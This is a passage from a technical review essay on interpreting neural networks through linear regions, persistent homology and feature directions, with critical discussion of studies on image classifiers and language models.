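| Yarbrough and colleagues | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 |

The number of units alone does not reliably predict how hard it is to list a network's regions. The network with 512 units could have up to 2^512 patterns, about 10^154, but its 6.4 million regions took less than 16 minutes to list on a 64-core processor. With hundreds of inputs, the count stays much closer to the maximum. A network with 30 units has at most about 1.07 billion patterns, and Drammis and colleagues found at least about a tenth of that number. Adding two units to each of the two layers multiplied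 both the number of regions and the running time by about ten. If that growth continued, a network with two layers of 50 units would have about 10^25 regions.

Researchers have so far learned only a little from the lists about how image classifiers work. Drammis and colleagues found that the second layer cuts a first-layer region into more pieces when more first-layer units are on. Among networks with 24 units, those with fewer layers were more accurate, and accuracy rose with the number of regions.

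The lists are more useful for small control systems. Yarbrough and colleagues use them to prove that a system, such as a pendulum with a neural network controller, always returns to rest. They train a ReLU network V that should be zero at the resting state, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every path the system can take. Since V is affine on each region, its lowest value there is at a corner, so checking the corners proves that V is positive throughout. A second test checks that V decreases. This worked for systems with up to ten variables, where V had only hundreds of regions.

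For larger networks, one can limit the count to a neighbourhood. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) estimates the number of regions around a given data point. Such a bound describes how complicated the network is only near that point.

### The cost of persistent homology

The cost of persistent homology depends little on the width of the representation. Distances between vectors with 4,096 entries take longer to compute than distances in three dimensions, but from then on the algorithm needs only the table of distances. Most of the cost comes from the simplices, above all the triangles and tetrahedra that fill in loops and voids. If the distance e grows until all of 1,000 points are connected, the numbers are

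C(1000, 3) = 166,167,000 triangles,

C(1000, 4) = 41,417,124,750 tetrahedra.

For 1,000 points, a table that uses four bytes for each face of each simplex takes about 2 gigabytes for the triangles and about 660 gigabytes for the tetrahedra. Doubling the number of points would give about 8 times as many triangles and 16 times as many tetrahedra. Computing b10, the number of 10-dimensional holes, would require simplices with 12 corners, and 1,000 points have about 2 × 10^27 of those. Naitzat and colleagues stopped at b2 when they tracked holes through the layers, so their results do not cover holes of higher dimension.

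Better software considerably reduces the time and memory required. Bauer's program Ripser (2021) generates matrix entries as needed instead of storing them all, and it skips many simplices whose effect it can determine in advance. A program can also stop raising e once one point is connected to all the others, because no holes are left at that point. These methods make it practical to compute loops for thousands of points, but the number of possible simplices still grows as a power of the number of points, and the exponent rises with the dimension of the hole.

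Subsampling is simpler. Reducing 1,000 points to 100 leaves 161,700 triangles and about 3.9 million tetrahedra, roughly 10,000 times fewer tetrahedra. But it also lowers the resolution, so holes smaller than the new gaps between points disappear. On a ten-dimensional set, 100 points amount to fewer than two per direction.

Sparse complexes are designed to preserve both large and small holes. In *Linear-Size Approximations to the Vietoris–Rips Filtration*, Sheehy (2013) gradually removes points as the scale e increases, because points close together become redundant at large scales. For a fixed accuracy, the number of simplices grows in proportion to the number of points, but the constant of proportionality rises steeply with a version of the data's intrinsic dimension. The method therefore works well for many points on a curve or surface, but much less well for a set with dozens of dimensions.

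### How many samples a shape needs

Faster computation does not help if the points are too sparse to show the shape. At 10 points per dimension, a curve needs 10 points, a surface 100, and a ten-dimensional manifold 10^10.

Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2008) made this precise in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*. They consider a closed, smooth manifold M of intrinsic dimension d, with samples drawn uniformly from it. The manifold's reach τ limits both how sharply M bends and how close it comes to itself. Around each sample they place a ball of radius ε, where ε is less than τ/2. With probability at least 1 - p, the union of the balls has the same Betti numbers as M if the number of samples is greater than

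A × [ln B + ln(1/p)].

A is the volume of M divided by the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius ε/4, and B is the same ratio for radius ε/8, apart from a small correction for curvature in each. The proof covers M with small balls and shows that, with this many samples, every ball probably contains at least one. Every point of M is then close to a sample, so the union of the larger balls has no false gaps.

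The formula does not include the dimension of the surrounding space, so without noise, a circle needs the same number of points in a plane as in the space of all photographs. The number of points needed depends strongly on the intrinsic dimension, as the figures for spheres of radius 1 show, with ε close to 1/2 and 95% confidence.

| Intrinsic dimension | Samples that guarantee the right Betti numbers |
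|---|---|
| 1 (circle) | about 175 |
| 2 (ordinary sphere) | about 2,550 |
| 10 | about 3 × 10^11 |
| 43 | about 10^42 |

No closed shape of the same size is smoother than a sphere. A manifold with the same volume as a sphere but half the reach requires half the ε and about 2^d times as many samples, which is about 1,000 times as many in ten dimensions and 9 trillion times as many in 43.

The theorem gives a sufficient number of samples, so fewer may be enough in practice, but the number needed can still grow exponentially with dimension. A manifold with reach τ can have a small handle anywhere, and the handle can't be detected if every sample misses it. The handle's share of the total volume can be on the order of τ^d.

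ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs. Pope and colleagues estimated its intrinsic dimension at between 26 and 43, so a grid with that many points would have fewer than two along each direction. For language models, where estimates are on the order of 10, researchers can produce as many representations as their budget allows. A grid with ten points along each of ten directions would need ten billion. Running that many short passages through a model would be expensive but possible, but the table of distances between their representations would have 5 × 10^19 entries.

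Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling what varies. The 72 photographs of a car that Whiteley and colleagues used form a clear ring because only the camera angle changes. Such an experiment can establish the shape of one chosen family of inputs from few samples, but not the shape of the set of all photographs.

### How noise hides holes

Suppose independent random noise with standard deviation σ is added to each of the D coordinates of every point. If two points were originally a distance s apart, their new squared distance is on average

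s² + 2Dσ².

The second term is the same for every pair and grows with D. For a circle of radius 1 and σ = 0.25, typical distances are as follows.

| Dimensions D | Points that started at the same place | Points that started on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 4,096 | 22.6 | 22.7 |

Without noise, the loop in a densely sampled circle lasts from a distance near 0 to about 1.73. With noise in 50 dimensions, typical distances would make it last only from about 2.5 to 3.0. Random variation between pairs of points shortens this range further and creates other loops that last about as long. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared distances vary at random by about 11, while the circle contributes at most 4, so many of a point's nearest neighbours will be from distant parts of the circle.

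Persistent homology is known for tolerating noise because of a stability theorem. If no point moves by more than δ, the ends of each bar move by at most 2δ. But noise of size σ in each of D coordinates moves a typical point by σ√D, which in this example is 1.8 in 50 dimensions and 16 in 4,096. The theorem still holds, but with movements this large it doesn't guarantee that a bar of length 1.73 survives.

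In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) found that high-dimensional noise made ordinary persistent homology miss the correct topology, and that earlier refinements of the method failed too. Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* that when there are few points and the number of dimensions grows, the bars stop describing the data reliably.

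Damrich and colleagues propose replacing straight-line distance with distances on a graph that joins each point to its nearest neighbours. One of these, diffusion distance, compares where random walks from two points are likely to be after a set number of steps. Another, effective resistance, treats each edge as an electrical resistor and measures the resistance between the two points. Both distances depend on all the paths between two points, so a few false edges across a loop change them less than they change the length of the shortest path. Damrich and colleagues used these distances to recover the correct topology of noisy artificial data and to detect loops in single-cell measurements of gene activity, which reflect the cycle of cell division.

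Hiraoka and colleagues instead reduce the number of dimensions with normalised PCA, and show that this lessens the problem. In the 50-dimensional example, projecting the points onto the plane of the circle would reduce the noise term from 6.25 to 0.25.

Graph distances and PCA can help only if the noise has not completely hidden the shape. Graph distances depend on most nearest neighbours being correct, and PCA works only if the shape lies mainly in a few directions with large variation. A projection can also create features that are absent from the original data, as the links in Ren and Lim's random projections suggest.

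Also, little of the noise in a trained network is random, because the same input normally gives the same representation. When researchers look for a loop that reflects an object's orientation, differences in lighting and background act as noise. These differences can have a shape of their own, which neither remedy is designed to remove.

### Restricting attention to the data manifold

Defenders of the geometric approach reasonably reply that researchers only have to describe the network on the data manifold. Nearly all of the 10^30 regions contain only images that look like static, and nobody needs to know how a classifier handles those. This leaves out some inputs that matter, such as pictures an attacker has altered, but it could still cover most of what a network does in ordinary use.

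Counting only the regions that meet a low-dimensional slice of the input space can leave far fewer to count. On a flat d-dimensional slice, a ReLU network behaves like a network with d inputs, so the formulas for counting regions apply with d in place of the full input dimension, 784. A real data manifold is curved, but the flat case gives a rough idea of the reduction for one layer of 100 units.

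| Dimension of the slice | Largest possible number of regions |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 2 × 10^13 |
| 26 | about 10^24 |
| 43 | about 10^29 |
| 100 or more | about 10^30 |

Listing every region is somewhat beyond what is feasible in ten dimensions and hopeless in 26. Wider layers make the problem worse, and a layer of 1,000 units can divide a 26-dimensional space into at most about 2 × 10^51 regions.

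In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah raises this reply himself and says he was once "personally quite invested in this approach". He now rejects it for tasks like vision and language. He argues that the data manifold certainly has fewer dimensions than the input space but must still have a great many. For example, any object could enter a natural photograph from any side, and each such change would be a movement along the manifold.

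He gives no number, but his argument suggests dimensions much higher than those measured, which are 26 to 43 for ImageNet and on the order of 10 for language models. Even if just ten kinds of object could enter the picture independently from each of four sides, that would make 40 directions, without counting any other change.

The two findings may be compatible. A nearest-neighbour estimate reflects variation at the distance between neighbouring samples, and a photo collection rarely contains two pictures that differ only in an object at the edge. Such estimates are also too low when the true dimension is high, and Pope and colleagues checked theirs on artificial dog images with no more than ten dimensions. However, Olah's thought experiment counts every possible change equally, including ones that are rare or barely affect the picture. The true dimension of photographs is therefore uncertain,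 but probably higher than the published estimates.

However, even the lowest ImageNet estimate is too high for an exhaustive description, because taking ten samples along each of 26 directions would require 10^26 photographs. The reply works only for simpler data, or for families of inputs in which researchers vary only a few things. MNIST is borderline, with estimates from 7 to 97.

Olah describes two ways around the problem that give up on covering the whole manifold. One is to study toy networks with low-dimensional inputs, and the other is to study a network only near a single input. He prefers to work from the parameters, which describe the network's behaviour on all inputs without listing any of them. The layer with 10^30 regions, for example, has only 78,500 weights and biases.

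## Linear regions and feature directions as units of explanation

Suppose a computer could list every linear region of a network, and count every hole in its data, at no cost. The list would give the network's output for every input, but it could still fail to explain how the network works. Take the function

f(x) = |x1| + |x2| + ... + |x30|.

A ReLU network can compute the sum of the absolute values of 30 inputs with 60 hidden units, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x). Each combination of input signs has its own linear region, so a list of the regions has 2^30 entries, about a billion, each with its own formula, such as x1 - x2 + x3 + ... + x30. The phrase "the sum of the absolute values of the inputs" describes the same function and identifies its parts and how they combine, which no single entry in the list does.

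Betti numbers leave out even more. The inputs with f(x) ≤ 1 form one piece without holes. This would also be true if the network took the largest of the 30 absolute values instead of their sum, or if it used only |x1|. An image classifier could recognise cows by their shape or by the grass around them, and in both cases the decision region for cows could be connected and free of holes.

The formula T x + t for a single region is more informative, since it shows how much each pixel affects the score. But the same pixel may be part of a cow in one photograph and part of the sky in another, so its weight doesn't identify the property the network responds to.

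### Olah's comparison with computer programs

In his 2022 essay, Olah compares a trained network with a compiled computer program, which no longer contains the names its programmer gave to things. The parameters correspond to the program's code, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the computer's memory. His argument has five steps:

1. A program may have far too many possible inputs to check one by one. A programmer can still understand it, because the code is a short description of what it does on all of them.
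2. A network's parameters are also a finite description of what it does on every input.
3. Each parameter describes how an earlier activation affects a later one, so its meaning depends on what both activations represent. In the same way, the line y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y are.
4. A layer's activations form a point in a high-dimensional space, so trying to understand them all at once brings back the original problem. Computer memory poses the same problem, which programmers solve by dividing it into variables.
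5. Researchers therefore need to split activations into parts that they can understand separately.

If a layer represents 1,000 properties that can each be present or absent, there are 2^1000 possible combinations, but researchers would have to identify only the 1,000 properties and the connections between them. Olah still expects this to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters, so their description would still be long.

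The argument depends most on the assumption that suitable parts exist. Training only rewards correct outputs, so a network's parts may not make sense to people the way a programmer's variables do. Olah is optimistic because activation functions act on each unit separately, which often encourages a network to represent one property with one unit. But many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah also mentions that transformers with only attention layers avoid the problem, because researchers can use linearity to describe every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs.

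In May 2025, Olah commented on *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), an essay based on his 2014 essay. He wrote that he had tried hard to use topology and had sometimes found it useful, but that after a decade he had not "gotten that much traction out of it". He had been more successful with feature directions and with circuits, which are networks of connected features. His view carries weight because he helped start the topological approach and followed his first essay with two more, though it reflects one researcher's experience rather than a controlled comparison of methods.

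### The case against directions alone

Suppose the features in a layer correspond to directions f1 to fk, each of length 1. The layer's representation of an input is then approximately

h = a1 f1 + ... + ak fk,

where a_i measures how strongly feature i is present. If the directions are perpendicular, the product h · f_i gives exactly a_i, so researchers can read each feature without knowing the others.

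A layer of width N has at most N mutually perpendicular directions. To represent more than N features, a network has to use directions that are not all perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. For example, three features can be assigned directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, reading feature 1 gives -1/2, which a ReLU unit changes to zero. If features 2 and 3 are both present with strength 1, reading feature 2 gives 1/2 instead of 1, and ReLU does not correct this error.

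Black, Sharkey and colleagues made the main attempt to explain larger networks through their linear regions, or polytopes, in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). They accept that some directions have clear meanings, but argue that each combination of features interferes in its own way, so people often cannot predict which units will switch on without calculating it.

They also object that the meaning of a direction can depend on the length of the activation vector. Suppose a layer passes a number a to two units, ReLU(a) and ReLU(a - 1). If a = 0.5, the units output (0.5, 0). If a = 2, they output (2, 1), which points in a different direction. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network labelled it a cheetah. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only within some range of lengths, and the theory of feature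 directions doesn't specify that range.

A network is affine within a single linear region, so this difficulty does not arise there. Neighbouring regions differ in the state of one unit, so their affine maps usually differ little unless that unit has unusually large weights. Black and colleagues therefore proposed that a feature could be a group of nearby regions with similar maps. To avoid listing regions, they compared activation patterns, which they call spline codes. A pattern that covers several layers also records the path an input takes through them.

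### Testing the polytope lens

Black and colleagues first tested whether small areas of activation space have a single meaning, using the convolutional image classifier InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small. Some units in such networks are clearly polysemantic. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. But when Black and colleagues grouped similar activations, most groups had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal, a string of DNA letters or an emotional state.

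Grouping the activation patterns instead gave similar results, although a pattern records only whether each unit is on. In GPT-2, one early group contained "http" and "https", and later groups contained the decimal points in numbers or expressions for spans of time. This suggests that patterns preserve much of the information in the activations. It is weaker evidence that regions explain polysemantic directions, because any network that gives similar inputs similar representations would produce meaningful groups. In the public discussion of the paper, a critic suggested a more demanding test, which is to measure how far each example lies along one polysemantic direction and check whether those numbers alone fall into meaningful groups.

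Black and colleagues ran one test of whether directions keep their meaning across region boundaries. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of a few directions using no negative values, to find 64 directions in one layer of GPT-2 Small. If regions were the only reliable units of meaning, these directions should have changed meaning from one region to the next. Most appeared to have a single meaning, and the same was true in InceptionV1. They concluded that some feature directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer.

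Next they tested whether boundaries are concentrated between different meanings. For pairs of photographs, they counted the units in InceptionV1 that were on for only one photograph, then divided by the distance between the two representations. This count misses any boundary that a straight line between the representations crosses twice. In the trained network, this density was lower for pairs from the same class than for pairs from different classes. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew in later layers, and was absent in an untrained network. Boundaries therefore reflect the classes to some extent, but not clearly enough to show where one class ends.

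In the last test, Black and colleagues examined the range of lengths over which a direction keeps its meaning. They multiplied the activations for an image by different factors and expected the predicted class to change where boundaries were dense. When they shrank the activations, they found a dense layer of boundaries about halfway to the origin. The layer also appeared when they replaced the activations with random noise, but not in an untrained network. When they enlarged the activations, the boundaries became sparser, yet the predicted class still changed often. The boundaries thus marked at most the lower end of the range. They cannot mark every change of class, because the predicted class can change within a single linear region, as it does in the two-unit interval network.

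Black and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't yet split representations into parts that can be understood separately, which Olah's argument requires. Clustering puts each representation in exactly one group, so if photographs vary in 20 independent properties, each present or absent, describing them fully takes about a million groups. A group for photographs of ducks on sunny days would not show what they share with other sunny photographs. Black and colleagues suggest looking for directions among the activation patterns instead of clustering them, but they are unsure whether the benefits of using regions justify the added complexity.

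### Can regions and directions agree?

Every ReLU network has linear regions, even one with random weights. The same critic therefore argued that describing a network by its regions must make a trained network easier to understand, as well as being exact. Black and colleagues' comparisons with an untrained network partly meet this objection, because they show that training changes where the boundaries lie. But the effects were modest, and the boundaries alone do not identify what the network has learned.

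The critic also argued that feature directions do not require the network as a whole to be linear. Researchers can read directions after each activation function and treat the nonlinear step as the computation that turns one set of meaningful directions into another. In the network that adds 30 absolute values, for example, each hidden unit measures how far one input lies above or below zero. Researchers can explain the network with these 60 meanings and the final sum, without examining its billion regions.

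Normalisation also favours encoding features as directions in transformers. Before each attention or feed-forward step, a transformer rescales the representation to roughly a standard length, which removes most information about its original length. This rescaling preserves the representation's direction, but it could easily move the representation into another region if a feature depended on a region that ends at a certain length.

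Black and colleagues replied that the two views can agree. If every boundary passes through the origin, each region is a cone, and multiplying a representation by a positive number never takes it out of its region. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar, 2023) shows that this occurs in Llama 2's feed-forward steps, because those steps have no biases. But it holds only for one step at a time. The model adds each step's output m to its input x. Doubling x leaves m unchanged, because the model normalises x before the step, so the sum changes from x + m to 2x + m, which usually points in a different direction. Scaling can therefore still affect later layers.

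Single linear regions may also be too small to serve as units of meaning. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) examines areas within which changing a representation barely affects a transformer's output. Its initial results suggest that these areas are much larger than linear regions. This fits Black and colleagues' proposal to group many regions together, and it means that the boundaries of individual regions mostly don't matter to the output.

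### Detecting toxic text

Balestriero and colleagues found a practical use for regions in language models without interpreting individual regions. They analyze each layer's feed-forward step separately. In Llama 2 and the similar Mistral model, this step contains many gating units, each of which opens or closes gradually around the boundary w_k · x = 0. These boundaries are flat in the space of the step's inputs, and the formula that Hanin and Rolnick used for ReLU networks gives the distance from a token's representation x to the nearest boundary.

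For each layer, they calculate seven statistics of a text. Four are the average, minimum, maximum and standard deviation, across tokens, of the share of gates that are open. The other three are the minimum, average and standard deviation of the distance to the nearest boundary. This gives 224 numbers for a 32-layer model. Calculating all 560 numbers for the 80-layer Llama 2 70B took about 0.2 seconds per text.

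They describe the feed-forward steps as exactly affine on each region if one treats the gates probabilistically. This is too strong for Llama 2, which multiplies each gate's output by a second linear function of the same input, so the result would be quadratic on a region even with sharp gates. The statistics can still be useful because they depend only on the region boundaries, not on an affine formula.

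To test the statistics, Balestriero and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate toxic texts from harmless ones. They scored each classifier by the percentage of times it ranked a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50. On a mixed collection, a linear classifier using the 224 numbers from Llama 2 scored 99.18, compared with 82.08 for the best of six existing detectors. A different classifier that used only the first three layers scored about 95 and took about as long as the existing detectors.

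Part of this success may come from recognising a text's source. The same statistics could be used to identify sources, such as a code repository or a collection of legal opinions, with average scores above 98. The score was only 89.80 in another version of the toxicity test, where the harmless texts included ordinary comments from the same Wikipedia discussions as many of the toxic ones. This is hard to reconcile with the main test's score of 99.18, because the description of that test also lists those comments among its harmless texts.

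However, the source of a text cannot explain all the results. In the public Jigsaw contest, which used only Wikipedia comments, the region statistics scored 99.88, against 98.85 for the best entry. In another test on Jigsaw comments, with labels for only a tenth of the training examples, their average score was 86.30. The statistics therefore contain information about toxicity, although a detector can rely on them more in some tests than in others.

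These condensed statistics give little insight into how the model recognises toxic language. Two patterns can open entirely different units and still have the same share of open gates, and averaging over tokens hides which word mattered. Balestriero and colleagues themselves consider such statistics best suited to broad distinctions. The method shows that researchers can use regions in a 70-billion-parameter model if they give up identifying what each region means.

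### Doubts about feature directions

Feature directions also have problems as units of explanation, and these problems favour geometric accounts. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, argues that many concepts lie along curves or surfaces and cites numerous examples from language models. Its own demonstration uses a small network trained on images of a car in a valley. The network predicts the next image from the current one and a push to the left or right. The researchers found that its representations of the car's position form a curved string.

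They then altered the representation to make the network draw the car in a different place. When they moved along the string, the car travelled smoothly over the hills. When they moved in a straight line between two points on it, the images became garbled or the car suddenly jumped. If positions lay on a circle, for example, a straight line between opposite positions would pass through the centre, which represents no position. The experiment shows how a straight-line intervention can fail, but the system was very simple and the researchers already knew which variable to look for.

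A second concern is that sparse autoencoders, a widely used tool for finding feature directions in language models, can split one structure into many features. A sparse autoencoder learns a large collection of directions and rewrites each representation as a sum of a few of them. Goodfire describes a surface on which a language model arranges words by how well they rhyme with the ending "-ore". A sparse autoencoder split this surface into 23 features, with labels such as words beginning with "Hor" and the word "correlation". Each feature described a small part of the surface, and none of the labels mentioned rhyme, which the parts had in common. Goodfire still considers sparse autoencoders valuable because they can break down a model's representations on a large scale without labelled examples.

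Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combine regions with directions. They assume that representations form many overlapping clouds, each with a centre μ and a few directions v1 to vk along which it spreads. A representation in a given cloud is then approximately

h = μ + a1 v1 + ... + ak vk.

The directions can differ from cloud to cloud, so many small flat pieces can together follow a curved surface. Shafran and colleagues fitted such models to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. They report that their method often steers a model's behaviour better than sparse autoencoders. On tests of locating where a model represents a concept, it outperformed other unsupervised methods and was competitive with supervised ones.

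This resembles Black and colleagues' idea that a direction may have a meaning only within a region. But Shafran and colleagues fit their regions to where the data lie instead of to where units switch on or off. Researchers can therefore choose the number of regions, and the method does not require piecewise linear activation functions.

Curved features do not necessarily refute the theory of feature directions. In the discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology*, Olah replied that linear representations need not conflict with the manifold hypothesis. A circle, for instance, can lie in the plane of two directions f1 and f2, with each point given by cos(θ) f1 + sin(θ) f2. The two directions describe the circle exactly, but neither may have a simple meaning by itself, in which case the interpretable unit is the whole circle.

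### Rieck's defence of geometry and topology

The other common complaint about these methods is still that they require too much computation. In his 2026 essay *The Better Lesson*, Rieck argues that critics often make this judgement too early. He is responding to Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which claims that general methods able to use more computing power eventually beat methods built on specialist knowledge. According to Rieck, reviewers use this lesson to reject mathematical ideas that seem hard to scale. But convolutional networks would have failed the same test in the 1980s. LeCun described them in 1989, and they overtook established methods for recognising images only in 2012, once graphics processors could train them quickly. Even a reviewer who expected computers to get faster could not have predicted that graphics processors would suit neural networks so well.

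Rieck separates tools that observe a network from tools that change how it processes data. To observe large language models, for example, he and his colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension around individual tokens. They used the estimates to predict when further training would be wasteful, detect overfitting, and recognise data a model had not been trained on. As an example of changing a network, they designed a small model for graphs, such as molecules, that learns functions measuring volume instead of passing messages between neighbouring points. He concedes that not all geometric and topological methods are computationally efficient yet.

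The history of convolutional networks is a good reason not to dismiss a method because it is slow on today's computers, but it is a weaker reason when the difficulty grows exponentially. Finding the holes in high-dimensional data would take an enormous number of photographs, which faster processors would not supply. Rieck's own examples avoid this problem because they don't require a complete description of a shape, but they also don't address which features a network uses. A local estimate of dimension can indicate that a model is memorising its training data, but researchers need other methods to find out what it has memorised.

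## Topology and manifolds inside language models

A language model reads sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, such as the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2. These inputs are discrete, so they do not form a continuous space that the model could bend or partition. The first layer replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding, and later layers produce activation vectors that also depend on the surrounding text. Topological studies of language models therefore examine clouds of these vectors.

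| One point for each | What the cloud shows |
|---|---|
| Token in the vocabulary | How the embeddings are arranged before the model reads any text |
| Prompt, usually its last token | Which texts have similar representations |
| Token within one prompt | How the parts of one text relate to each other |
| Step of a written solution | Which steps are similar in meaning |

A loop in a point cloud of prompts is a ring of texts in which each text resembles its neighbours, while a loop in a point cloud of one prompt's tokens is a ring of word fragments.

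### Loops among prompts

Persistent homology normally examines one layer at many distance scales. Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, instead kept the scale fixed and followed holes from layer to layer. Their method, zigzag persistence, has three steps:

1. In each layer, connect every prompt's vector to its four nearest neighbours, and fill in the triangles and higher-dimensional simplices.
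2. Between each pair of adjacent layers, insert a shape that contains only the simplices present in both.
3. Record the layers in which each hole appears and disappears.

The inserted shapes show whether a loop in one layer continues a loop in the layer before. Gardinazzi and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 16 sets of 500 prompts.

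A graph like this always contains many loops. Connecting each of 500 points to four neighbours creates at least 1,000 edges. At most 499 edges can join 500 points without closing a loop, so at least 501 edges close one, although triangles fill some of these loops. The number of loops therefore provides little information about the texts, and how long the loops last is more informative. Most loops that formed in early layers soon disappeared, while those that formed around the middle lasted longest. The last two or three layers rearranged the prompts again.

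Gardinazzi and colleagues used these results to choose which layers to remove to make a model smaller. They removed the layers where loops were most likely to persist into nearby layers, assuming that these layers change little. They compared this with two simpler methods, which measure how similar the representations are before and after a layer. The two simpler methods chose the same layers. The table gives accuracy in percent on three standard tests, in the order full model, topological pruning, similarity pruning.

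| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45.7 / 37.4 / 44.0 | 58.5 / 44.7 / 42.8 | 74.4 / 68.7 / 67.7 |
| Llama 3 | 65.1 / 53.4 / 53.4 | 61.4 / 41.6 / 41.6 | 77.1 / 70.0 / 70.0 |
| Mistral | 62.4 / 53.2 / 38.2 | 62.8 / 36.7 / 34.5 | 77.4 / 66.5 / 63.8 |
| Pythia | not tested | 49.7 / 31.4 / 35.0 | 63.3 / 55.7 / 58.1 |

Topology did better in five of the 11 comparisons, equally well in three and worse in three. Its only large advantage was 15 points for Mistral on MMLU. The method shows where in the network the prompts' neighbours change, but not what the prompts in a loop have in common.

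In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) tracked how clouds of prompts changed during fine-tuning rather than from layer to layer. They trained four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to be helpful, harmless or both. At each saved stage of training, they computed barcodes for clouds of 250 prompts and measured how much the barcodes had changed since the previous stage. The loops changed most near the start, around step 20 in the Gemma model. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and training goal, the change was significantly more concentrated in the first third of training than if the stages had been in random order.

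Three simpler measures also detected the early burst: the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between points. In one Gemma run, persistent homology showed that the loops kept changing after the centre and variance had settled by about step 35. The study doesn't identify what caused this later activity. Some of it may come from short bars that mean nothing, since a random cloud of matching size and dimension also produced about 238 loops.

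Malhotra and colleagues also report that the three training goals leave distinguishable topological traces, but the evidence is weak because the separation they claim at the end of training comes from one run per goal. The usual test is to shuffle the labels "helpful", "harmless" and "both" among the runs and see whether the differences shrink. With only one run per goal, shuffling the labels leaves the total separation unchanged, so the test cannot work. When the researchers repeated the early part of training three times per goal in three models, they found no detectable difference between the goals, with p-values from 0.92 to 0.998.

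### Predicting labels from barcodes

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, tried to use barcodes to detect ill-posed questions, which are ambiguous, leave out necessary information or contradict themselves. They treated each question's tokens at one layer as a point cloud and reduced the cloud's barcodes to seven numbers, three for connected pieces and four for loops. They then trained a simple classifier on these numbers for each of eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

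On AmbigQA, where the task is to tell clear questions from ill-posed ones, the seven topological numbers averaged a macro-F1 score of 78.6 (out of 100, with every class weighted equally). A classifier using seven selected neurons averaged 75.5, and the best prompting method averaged 54.1. The neurons did better than the topological numbers in three of the eight models. On a harder task with nine classes, the averages were 39.4 for the topological numbers, 36.6 for the neurons and 35.8 for prompting, and the topological numbers came first in four of the eight models.

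The comparison does not establish whether topology itself accounts for the advantage. Jiang and colleagues limited the other classifier to seven neurons so that both had the same number of inputs, although a layer has thousands of units. The lengths of the bars for connected pieces are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that joins all the points, so the three numbers for pieces summarise distances between tokens. The main results include no comparison with the average distance or the number of tokens, either of which might carry much of the same information.

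Jiang and colleagues also used the seven numbers to increase how often two models' responses acknowledged that a question was unclear. For each question, they found training questions with similar barcodes and separated those where the model's response had acknowledged the problem from those it had answered directly. They then added the difference between the two groups' average activations to the model's activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, 76% of responses on AmbigQA then acknowledged the problem, compared with 42% for a method that used one direction for all questions and changed only seven neurons. The topological method also did better in the other three tests, though its results varied widely between runs. The gain might come from choosing a separate direction for each question or from changing more than seven neurons, rather than from topology.

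Tan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Reasoning*, applied persistent homology to the text models write rather than to their activations. Eight models each solved 180 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A separate language model turned each written step into a vector, and the researchers scored how well the steps matched those of an expert solution. They tried to predict this score from the shape of the cloud formed by the vectors.

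Topological features explained 23.6% of the variation in the scores on average, compared with 6.4% for features of a graph linking the steps, such as its diameter. Part of this gap arose because there were 28 topological features and only six graph features. With 180 solutions, 28 columns of random numbers would explain about 16% on average, and six columns about 3%. After the standard correction for the number of features, the figures were 11.2% and 3.2%, so the topological features still explained more than the graph features, but little of the overall variation. Tan and colleagues warn that dividing the text or turning it into vectors differently could create or remove loops without changing the reasoning. They regard the features as correlates of quality, not as a map of the argument.

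### Do token embeddings form one manifold?

Unlike persistent homology, many methods require the points to lie on a manifold. The neighbour-counting test by Robinson and colleagues rejected this assumption for the token embeddings of four language models. On a log-log plot of a token's neighbour count against distance, a manifold gives a straight line whose slope is its dimension. If the slope changes significantly at some distance, the test rejects a manifold with limited curvature.

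A token can fail this test for a fairly harmless reason. Points inside a long rope spread in three directions at small distances but only along the rope at larger ones, so the slope falls from 3 to 1. Robinson and colleagues therefore also tested for a more general shape, the fibre bundle, in which the slope can fall but not rise as distance grows. A balloon on a string would fail this test too. Near a point on the string, neighbours lie only along the string, but their number grows much faster once the distance reaches the balloon, so the slope rises.

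| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens where the test rejects a manifold | Tokens where it rejects a fibre bundle, at small / large distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 |

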